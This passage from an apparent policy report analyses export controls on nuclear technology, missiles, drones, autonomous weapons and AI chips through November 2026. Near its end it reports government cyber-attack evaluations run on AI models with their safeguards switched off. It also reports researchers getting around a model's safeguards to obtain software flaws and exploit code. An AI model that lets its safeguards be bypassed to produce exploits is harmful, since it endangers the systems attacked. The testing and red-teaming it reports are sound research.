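Christopher Ford, who represented the United States on nuclear nonproliferation under George W. Bush, rejects the link between disarmament promises and enforcement. In *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the "Credibility Thesis"* (2009), he says the idea rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the holders, especially the United States, lack credibility on disarmament, and that other countries would help much more against proliferation if the holders became credible.

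In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama committed the United States to a world without nuclear weapons. Ford (2010), in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, found little sign that other countries had responded. North Korea tested a second device, and Syria obstructed inspectors. The UN did impose tougher sanctions on Iran, but Ford attributes them to Iran's own behaviour, including its secret enrichment plant near Qom and its rejection of a deal to supply reactor fuel. He adds that Russia and China, whose votes were needed to pass the sanctions, showed no interest in abolishing nuclear weapons.

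Ford is persuasive about the sanctions, but the rest of his test is weaker. Eighteen months is a short time for governments to change their export laws or their votes. Ford also says, with approval, that American nuclear policy had barely changed under Obama. If so, other countries had seen only a speech and modest further cuts, and their lack of response is weak evidence of how they would react to a larger change. His longer-term evidence, that proliferation problems grew while arsenals shrank after the Cold War, comes from a period when much else changed too.

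He also says supporters make the idea impossible to disprove, because they can always say that the holders should have disarmed more or for better reasons. This is a fair criticism of some supporters. They could answer it by stating in advance which promise should produce which response, and researchers have since tried such tests.

Ford suspects that some governments demand disarmament so that they always have an excuse not to cooperate. Iran's conduct gives this suspicion some support. According to Hibbs, Iran has framed the dispute over its nuclear programme in terms of Articles IV and VI since 2003, after inspectors had begun to uncover its undeclared work. India's record also raises doubts about its sincerity, since Mukherjee called for non-discriminatory disarmament in the same statement in which he sought an exemption for India alone. Still, even an insincere complaint can do harm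 if it convinces other governments, and it is more convincing when holders break their promises.

Another objection is that governments decide about nuclear weapons mainly by looking at threats and allies. South Korea, for example, sought a bomb in the 1970s because it doubted American protection, and faster disarmament would hardly have reassured it. *Rethinking the Road to Zero*, a brief from the American defence research centre CSBA, argues that deep American cuts could encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons. An ally that no longer trusts American protection has more reason to want its own bomb, perhaps enough to pursue one despite strict controls.

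American nuclear weapons may reduce Japan's demand for a bomb while increasing demand in countries they threaten, such as North Korea. The net effect of a cut therefore depends on which countries are close to deciding whether to build a bomb, and on politics. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) argue in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* that preventing nuclear war requires more attention to politics than to the number or quality of weapons.

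The holders have also made promises about security, which may matter more to an entrant than Article VI does. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States assured it that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine did not have full operational control of the weapons, so they might not have protected it. But a government that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour will probably pay more attention to what happened to Ukraine than to how many warheads the holders have dismantled.

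## Missiles, drones and autonomous weapons when many suppliers can sell

Few countries have ever been able to sell an enrichment plant, so the nuclear suppliers had some chance of closing the market together. Far more countries can build a ballistic missile, and more still can build an armed drone. Anyone can buy most of the parts for a small drone. These weapons are a test of whether a barrier to entry survives when capable sellers stay outside the agreement, or when suppliers have nothing scarce to withhold.

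### The line at 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the supplier group for missiles and uncrewed aircraft, divide their control list into two categories. Category I covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with major subsystems such as engines and guidance sets. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, governments considered 500 kg the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km the shortest useful range for a strategic strike.

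According to the MTCR's guidance, members should approve Category I exports only rarely, whatever the buyer wants them for. Officials call this a strong presumption of denial. The only exports banned outright are factories for Category I systems. Category II covers lighter systems that can still fly 300 km, plus parts and materials that often have civilian uses. Governments decide on Category II exports case by case, but they presume refusal if they think the buyer wants the goods for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

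All this depends on each government's restraint. A member must consult before making a sale that another member has refused, but nobody can veto its exports and no inspectors check what it ships. The penalties come from American law, which requires sanctions on companies and governments that sell listed missile technology to certain countries. The sanctions usually last two years, as they did in the dispute over India's rocket engine.

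Since January 1993 members have also tried to stop the spread of missiles intended for chemical and biological warheads, which can be much lighter than nuclear ones. This made the rules harder to apply, because an official can read a missile's range and payload from its specification but has to guess what kind of warhead a buyer will put on a small missile.

The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime include most of the main missile manufacturers, but not China, Iran, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. Israel has pledged to follow the rules anyway. China made a similar pledge when it applied to join in 2004, but members rejected its application because Chinese organisations were still supplying missile technology to countries such as North Korea. That was a reasonable objection, but it left one of the world's largest arms industries outside the group. Eurasia Review's *More Than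 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* reports that the same five countries have also not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement under which about 140 states announce missile launches in advance.

### Argentina's Condor and North Korea's Scuds

In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on the Condor II, a ballistic missile meant to carry about 500 kg roughly 1,000 km. European engineers and companies supplied much of the technology, so the project was vulnerable to export refusals of the kind the MTCR's founders agreed on in 1987. European governments tightened their licensing, Egypt withdrew in 1989, and Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s. The Arms Control Association lists the Condor II first among the cases that the MTCR's supporters count as successes for the regime.

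Other things changed in Argentina at the same time. Carlos Menem, who became president in 1989, was short of money and wanted better relations with the United States, which was pressing him to scrap the missile. This is close to the best case that defenders of export controls make for delay, because refusals made the Condor slower and more expensive to develop, and before it was ready Argentina had a president who preferred to trade it away. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993.

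Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan also shelved missile or space-rocket programmes, and Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed missiles partly to improve their chances of joining the supplier group. Most of these governments relied on American goodwill or wanted more of it, so the group's effect is hard to separate from that of the United States, its most powerful member. South Korea's limits followed American policy. In 1979 it agreed to build no missile with a range above 180 km. The United States raised the limit to 300 km in 2001 and 800 km in 2012, and dropped it in 2021, as North Korea's arsenal grew.

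North Korea got Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt around 1980, copied them, and was selling them to Iran by the late 1980s. Syria, Libya, Pakistan and Yemen later bought missiles or missile technology from it. Members of the MTCR could refuse to help North Korea, but they had no way to stop it from selling to others. In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded the ship So San and found 15 North Korean Scuds on their way to Yemen. The United States let the ship continue because neither the seller nor the buyer had broken any international law. The UN Security Council did not ban North Korean missile exports until 2006.

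The Condor partners needed European help for years, which gave governments a chance to block each contract, whereas Yemen needed only one willing seller and a ship. A single outsider selling finished missiles can therefore undo much of what 35 members achieve by refusing to supply parts, but buyers are limited to the quality the outsider can offer. North Korea's customers got an inaccurate missile of 1950s and 1960s design, though it was good enough to threaten a city.

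### How armed drones spread

Drones came under the missile rules almost by accident. When the rules were written in 1987, most drones were short-range scouts or targets for testing missiles, and a one-way target drone resembles a cruise missile. A modern armed drone flies for hours, fires its weapons and returns, as an aircraft does, but the rules still treated it as a missile.

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counted three countries with armed drones before 2011: the United States, Britain and Israel. Another 18 obtained them between 2011 and 2019, for a total of 21. Other counts are lower. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann) put the number at almost a dozen in 2016, and the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) gave 12, out of 95 countries with military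 drones. Definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a country can buy a drone able to carry weapons without anyone confirming that it does.

The jump after 2011 coincided with China's arrival as a seller. Of the 18 new countries, 11 bought armed drones from China, while the United States exported them only to France. According to the full article, which Al Majalla republished, nine of those 11 buyers were not democracies when they first acquired the drones, and non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them in this period. The article attributes much of the difference to supply, because China attaches fewer conditions to its sales. The difference could also reflect demand, since governments fighting rebels at home have an obvious use for armed drones and many of them are not democracies.

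Turkey then overtook China in sales of armed drones. The think tank CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them. The six countries that acquired their first military drones in 2022 all bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. African countries received 33 drone transfers of all kinds in the 25 years to 2019 and 51 in the next four years.

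| Seller | Position in the MTCR | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Member since 1997 | About 45 of the 69 armed-drone sales |
| China | Outside, says it follows the rules | About 18 of the 69, and the main supplier before 2018 |
| United States | Founding member | About 6 of the 69 |
| Israel | Outside, has pledged to follow the rules | Dominated the early drone market with the United States |
| Iran | Outside | One-way attack drones for Russia, Tajikistan, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad |

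Turkey, the largest seller, is thus a member in good standing. The TB2 carries about 150 kg, far below the Category I line, so Turkey can license it case by case without breaking its commitments. China says its export models fall just below the line. The agreement would have allowed most of these sales even if every manufacturer had joined and it had been perfectly enforced.

The MTCR looks better when judged by its original purpose. Its founders wanted to stop the sale of systems that could deliver a nuclear warhead, and neither the TB2 nor the small attack drones can carry one. The MTCR's threshold seems to have influenced what manufacturers offered for export. But buyers wanted to destroy tanks and rebel camps, and a light drone was enough to do that.

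### Whether American restraint only moved the sales

American officials and manufacturers had complained for years that they were losing the market to China because of the rules. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, even if they met the Category I test. This exempted the Predator and the Reaper, the best-known American armed drones, from the presumption of denial, which still applied to faster cruise missiles. The United States made the change alone, after failing to get the consensus it needed to amend the rules.

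New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defended the decision, arguing that the MTCR was "gravely out of date" for many drones, which posed far less of a threat than a nuclear missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports critics' concern that the new interpretation gives countries more ways around the rules. If one member can reclassify a weapon it wants to sell, other members can do the same.

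In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. CNAS (2017) had recommended a similar change, along with sales of armed drones to close partners. Both changes are roughly what we would expect from the cartel condition discussed earlier, once outside suppliers are winning sales.

The complaint that American restraint merely shifted sales to other suppliers is best supported for America's own partners. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which uses SIPRI's figures, shows that China exported 181 drones to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, with 57 per cent going to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. All three are long-standing customers for American weapons, and in 2020, after the rules changed, Washington approved a sale of armed drones to the Emirates. American refusals did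 not keep these countries from getting armed drones, and the United States lost some control over how buyers use them. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers, while China requires no such permission from its buyers.

CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after 2020, when the MTCR no longer applied to them. This weakens the complaint, because American sales should have risen if the MTCR had been the main obstacle. American drones cost far more than Turkish ones and take longer to deliver. The US government also has its own reasons to refuse some buyers, including a 2015 policy that required buyers to promise to obey human rights law. American companies probably could never have made many of the sales that China and Turkey did. The data end in 2023, so they cannot show whether the 2025 change made a difference.

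The complaint also leaves out the years before 2011. The United States began using armed drones in 2001, and a decade later the only other countries that had them were Britain and Israel. This may be partly because the United States and Israel were reluctant to sell them, although few governments had yet seen much reason to want them.

If China had also refused to sell armed drones, and none of its 11 customers had found another source, 10 countries would have had them in 2019 instead of 21. That is a rough upper limit on what a complete cartel might have achieved. The other seven newcomers got theirs without China. Turkey and Iran developed their own, and both went on to sell them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* quotes Horowitz telling Bloomberg that the spread of armed drones was "inevitable because of Chinese exports". The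 Turkish record suggests that Chinese restraint would have delayed the spread by a few years.

Acquiring armed drones does not necessarily give a state a useful air force. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued in 2016 that drones would rarely win wars between states, because air defences can shoot them down. Azerbaijan's success with drones against Armenia in 2020 weakened that argument, and the war in Ukraine made such losses matter less, because an army that loses thousands of cheap drones can send more.

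### Which parts of an autonomous weapon a government can control

The UN expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those steps. The description includes some machines that contain no AI. It leaves out most military drones, including most armed ones, because a remote pilot chooses their targets.

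An export control works only if there is an object to stop at the border. Some parts of a small autonomous weapon are much easier to stop than others, and the ranking below is approximate.

| Part | Who makes it | Prospects for control |
|---|---|---|
| Large airframes and jet engines | Aerospace companies | Good. The makers are few and the products are easy to see |
| Military explosives and fuzes | Licensed arms factories | Fair against small groups, poor against states |
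| High-grade thermal and radar sensors | Specialist companies | Fair. Many governments already license exports |
| Small airframes, motors and batteries | The commercial drone industry, mostly in China | Poor without Chinese help |
| Cameras and processors | Consumer electronics companies | Poor |
| Navigation and image-recognition software | Anyone, often free of charge | Very poor once somebody has published it |

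Autonomy is difficult to control because it comes from the items at the bottom of the table. A government can make it hard to buy a large aircraft or a good warhead, but those controls apply equally to weapons with a human pilot. Hardly anything in the table is used only in autonomous weapons.

Inspectors would face the same problem. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a smart weapon can look just like a dumb one. An inspector would have to read the software, which no army wants to show to a rival, and the owner could install a different version after the inspector left. Continuous monitoring might catch this, but a harmless update on the eve of a war could then set off a false alarm. Engineers could instead build the permitted program permanently into the hardware, but armies that expect to adapt to an enemy's jamming every few weeks would strongly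 object.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest controlling things that outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could prohibit all armed small drones, piloted or not. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could tell from a distance which ones carried nuclear warheads. States could also agree on how machines must behave, for example how close an uncrewed warship may come to other vessels. Such rules can prevent accidents between navies, but they don't stop a newcomer from building such ships.

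Specialised chips are the remaining possibility, but they matter mostly for training the largest AI models. A drone can run a small image-recognition program on the kind of processor found in consumer goods.

### What Ukraine has shown about cost and scale

Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small first-person-view drones that year. A pilot flies each one through a video link and crashes it into the target. These drones typically cost a few hundred dollars each. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann put the price of one Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, at $130 million, which would buy 260,000 of the small drones at $500 each.

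Some autonomy is now sold as an add-on for drones. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under an American contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. The kit lets a drone keep following a target after jamming has cut the video link. The pilot still picks the target, so a drone with the kit probably falls outside the UN experts' description. Enabling the drone to pick its own targets is largely a software problem, but getting it to do so reliably, without hitting the wrong people, is much harder.

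Cheap drones also make a range limit less meaningful. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several airfields. None of those drones could fly close to 300 km. Journalists reported that the drones ran on ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists started in the 2000s.

China controls the one chokepoint in this market. Chinese companies make most of the world's commercial drones and a large share of the parts, and since 2023 the Chinese government has required export licences for some of them. Ordinary goods can evidently be scarce if nearly all of them come from one country. But Russia and Ukraine both kept getting Chinese parts, often through intermediaries, and Ukrainian companies started making more of their own. As with India's reactors, restricting supply encouraged the buyer to build its own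 industry, which took wartime Ukraine a couple of years.

Autonomous weapons have spread less than the drones that might carry them. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, cites activists who say armed forces have in a few instances used drones that can strike independently but have not adopted them widely. People outside the armies involved cannot be very sure of this, because public information often does not show how much a human decided in a particular attack.

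### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol.

Progress has been slow, even for disarmament. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2021) called the decisions of the December 2021 review conference a missed opportunity and hoped for a binding agreement soon. Two years later, members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let them work on the content while disagreeing about whether it would be legally binding. The experts agreed on a set of elements in 2026.

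Most states want to go further. The UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. A year later, 163 states supported a call for negotiations. Before the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed talks on binding rules, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate.

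The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without that mandate. Members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group can recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, so members have put off the main question until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

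Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, says that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or could accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine's position is notable because few countries depend more on drones. A protocol might suit Ukraine if it also bound Russia, but less so if Russia refused to join.

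### Whether a ban would shut out newcomers

The UN human rights office warns that autonomous weapons which target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The warning is sensible because if large arms companies never mass-produce such weapons, there are fewer to sell, steal or copy. Iran, for example, shot down or captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, and according to the New Lines Institute's *As Drones Proliferate Authoritarian Regimes Profit*, it now flies copies.

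A treaty on its own does little to change the cost or difficulty of making a weapon from ordinary goods. It deters mainly by raising the penalty for getting caught. Suppose a cheap autonomous weapon costs 2 units, takes a year to build and has a 0.9 chance of success, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 0.6 chance of exposure. If the penalty is 5, an entrant goes ahead when it values the weapon above about 6. For a state with trade and alliances to lose, a ban that raised the penalty to 30 would lift this threshold to about 25. An armed group that other governments are already trying to destroy faces no extra penalty, so its threshold stays at about 6.

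Cost and delay keep even entrants that fear nobody from acquiring an expensive weapon like a nuclear bomb. For a cheap weapon, fear of the consequences is nearly the only barrier. A ban on cheap weapons would therefore restrain the states that care about their standing but not the entrants that worry people most.

Lamberth and Scharre argue more generally that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they think it is, and that agreements succeed most often when the weapon is not especially valuable. Almost every state has renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. An agreement also becomes harder to reach as more countries acquire the weapon. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has little effect on whether restraint lasts, and that the fear of an enemy answering in kind matters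 more. They cite a study of 48 wars between states, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

States may abandon a rule in wartime if it takes away a weapon's advantage. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, and Germany later stopped complying. A rule that a human must approve each drone strike could also be abandoned, because jamming breaks the link between the drone and the person approving the strike.

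A ban can hold even when a weapon is widely available, though. Any country with a chemical industry can make poison gas, but the ban on it has mostly held, with occasional use by governments that were already outcasts. Gas was easier to give up because it is of limited use against troops with masks. States also banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army relied on them. Lamberth and Scharre think bans are easier to agree on before armies rely on the weapon, and Cordula Droege of the Red Cross makes the same point in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. If they are right, the two years that governments have just given themselves will make agreement harder, since armies are buying guidance kits in the meantime.

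The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, which would let armies keep their automatic air defences. More governments could accept this than a complete ban. But the same drone may be able to target a tank or a person, depending on its software, and Lamberth and Scharre find that states obey complete bans in wartime better than rules that allow some uses. A ban on all armed small drones would be far easier to check, but Ukraine, which buys them by the million, would never accept it.

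The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is probably the closest precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and friendly governments negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because consensus there had failed, and supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could do the same. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, joined but left in 2025 and 2026 because they wanted mines for defence. Yet the treaty helped to end nearly all open international trade in these mines, even by countries that had not signed it, though armed groups that could no longer buy them made their own.

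## AI chips and models when few suppliers can sell

Dozens of countries can build an armed drone, but only one company sells the machines that print the finest details of advanced computer chips. AI developers need thousands of these chips to train the most capable models. Armies and intelligence agencies want these models to break into computers, analyse images and plan operations. If barriers are stronger when supply is concentrated, controls on AI chips should work much better than controls on drones.

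### Who controls each step of chipmaking

A company such as Nvidia uses specialised software to design an AI chip, but a separate factory makes it. The factory projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer layer by layer, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers. Other factories make the very fast memory that the processor needs beside it. Dubach (2026) estimates that the Dutch company ASML has about 100 per cent of the market for EUV machines, and that two American companies have over 90 per cent of the market for design software.

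| Step | Main suppliers | What China has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States) | Domestic tools that cover part of the work |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Huawei and several smaller designers |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older machines, which make comparable chips more slowly and with more defects |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, which has no EUV machines |
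| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Domestic makers, some years behind |

No government controls the whole supply chain, but the United States comes closest. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods that foreigners make with American technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so TSMC needs an American licence to make some chips for Chinese customers. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, under American pressure, also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Having a few suppliers under one dominant power is close to the arrangement recommended in Gheorghe's cartel theory.

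The controls are easiest to enforce on the machines, because an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and ASML's own engineers install and service it. Finished chips are harder to control because they are small enough to carry in a suitcase. A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet without importing anything.

### American chip controls from 2022 to November 2026

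In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Officials mainly cited military uses as the reason. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in the Cairo Review, describes the broader aim as slowing China's progress in AI while American companies pursued their own lead.

The first version of the rule had two thresholds, one for a chip's computing speed and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, keeping the computing speed but slowing the data exchange enough that the chip needed no licence. The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many H800s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 2,048 of them to train V3, the model that first drew wide attention to the company. An entrant that settles for a pressure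 gauge just below the control threshold avoids the controls in much the same way, except that here the seller designed the product to fall below the threshold.

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much wider rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes its three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and the rest faced caps on how much computing power they could import. Poland, Switzerland and Israel were in the capped group, and several governments complained.

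The diffusion rule also put AI models under export control for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and developers of closed models keep them private. But according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a licence to anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, and open-weight models were exempt. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by publishing its weights, making them available even to the countries the rule was meant to exclude.

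The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The older controls on China stayed in place, but some sellers seem to have misread the change. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences, as they had since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) infers that American companies may have sold these buyers an unknown number of chips for over a year. FDD favours tougher controls, but the guidance also suggests that some sellers had not been applying for licences.

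The United States changed its policy on direct chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the H800, and it allowed the chip again that summer. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

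The Chinese government then limited the purchases itself. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July, although more buyers had American licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips under Chinese import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, as far as outsiders could tell, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not let them into the mainland.

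On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted sales to data centres abroad that would give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, though it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures against the new rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

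For most of 2026, the Chinese government kept more H200s out of the country than the United States did. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most powerful AI at any cost. It could equally be a sign that the Chinese government will accept slower progress now to give its own chipmakers customers. China also had good reason not to depend on American policy, which had reversed twice in 2025.

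### Compute, smuggling and the model gap

The United States has a large lead in compute, the computing power available for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's compute for leading models at about 90 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in the group's database of AI supercomputers and China had about 15 per cent. The database covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so the true ratio may not be five to one. American technology companies spend much more on data centres than Chinese companies do and would have more compute even without export controls.

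Evidence on China's own chip production supports the controls more directly. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and other estimates were higher. CSIS also reported in 2025 that front companies had obtained more than two million unpackaged processors for Huawei from TSMC, the one leading manufacturer. Controls that rely on a single manufacturer can fail in this way when it cannot identify the real buyer.

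Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 AI chips into China in the previous year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The leak would be serious at the top of that range but minor at the bottom. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

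Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips and had returned to Nvidia's. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the controls are a large part of why China has focused on spreading cheap open-weight models that come close to the best American ones.

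Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models and American companies lead in closed ones, so people often treat these figures as the gap between the two countries.

A gap measured in months can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

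| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control of a program through a known flaw, 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same performance.

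Graylin and Rosenwasser say the gap narrowed over three years of tightening controls, and they treat this as evidence that denial failed. But we can't judge the effect of the controls without knowing how large the gap would be without them. Chinese developers might have caught up, or they might be just as far behind because they lacked talent or money. The early controls were also weak, since Nvidia could sell the H800 until late 2023 and Chinese companies could train on those chips for years afterwards.

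Release timing also affects the gap. A closed developer may test a model for months before releasing it, which makes an open-weight competitor look closer than it is. A developer that is behind can also learn from published research or train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Distillation would reduce the measured gap even if chip controls were having a strong effect, but a developer that relied on it would have trouble getting ahead.

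### How long a shortage of compute matters

Chatham House's main objection to treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is that developers adapt by finding more efficient methods. An invented case gives an idea of how fast. A developer has a tenth of a competitor's compute, and the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls threefold every year. The developer reaches that level after a delay of

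log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the delay is about 1.3 years.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction each year. Its plausible range was five to fourteen months, so the delay could be 1.4 to 3.9 years. Progress may also be slower for a developer short of chips, because finding efficient methods takes many experiments, and some methods help mainly in very large training runs.

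Better methods help a developer reach a fixed level, but they don't close the gap with a leader who uses the same methods and ten times the compute. Suppose that both developers also increase their training compute fourfold every year. Combined with the better methods, this multiplies each developer's effective compute by 12 a year, and the one with a tenth of the compute stays about 11 months behind for as long as this continues. On the same assumptions, a four-month gap would mean that the leader has only about 2.3 times as much compute. If Chinese developers are at a larger disadvantage than that, distillation or better engineering must be making up much of the difference.

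The value of a delay depends on the purpose of the controls. If the worry is that a hostile government will get a model able to find flaws in power grids, a two-year delay gives grid operators two years to repair them, after which the control is no longer needed. If the aim is to keep American forces' AI better than that of Chinese forces, the gap between the two matters more. Compute also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which comparisons of the best models don't measure. A government with an equally good model but a fifth of the chips could still do much less with it.

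### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

A closed model gives its home government a different kind of chokepoint. Customers send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can cut off all customers at once. The United States cut off its allies this way in June 2026.

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

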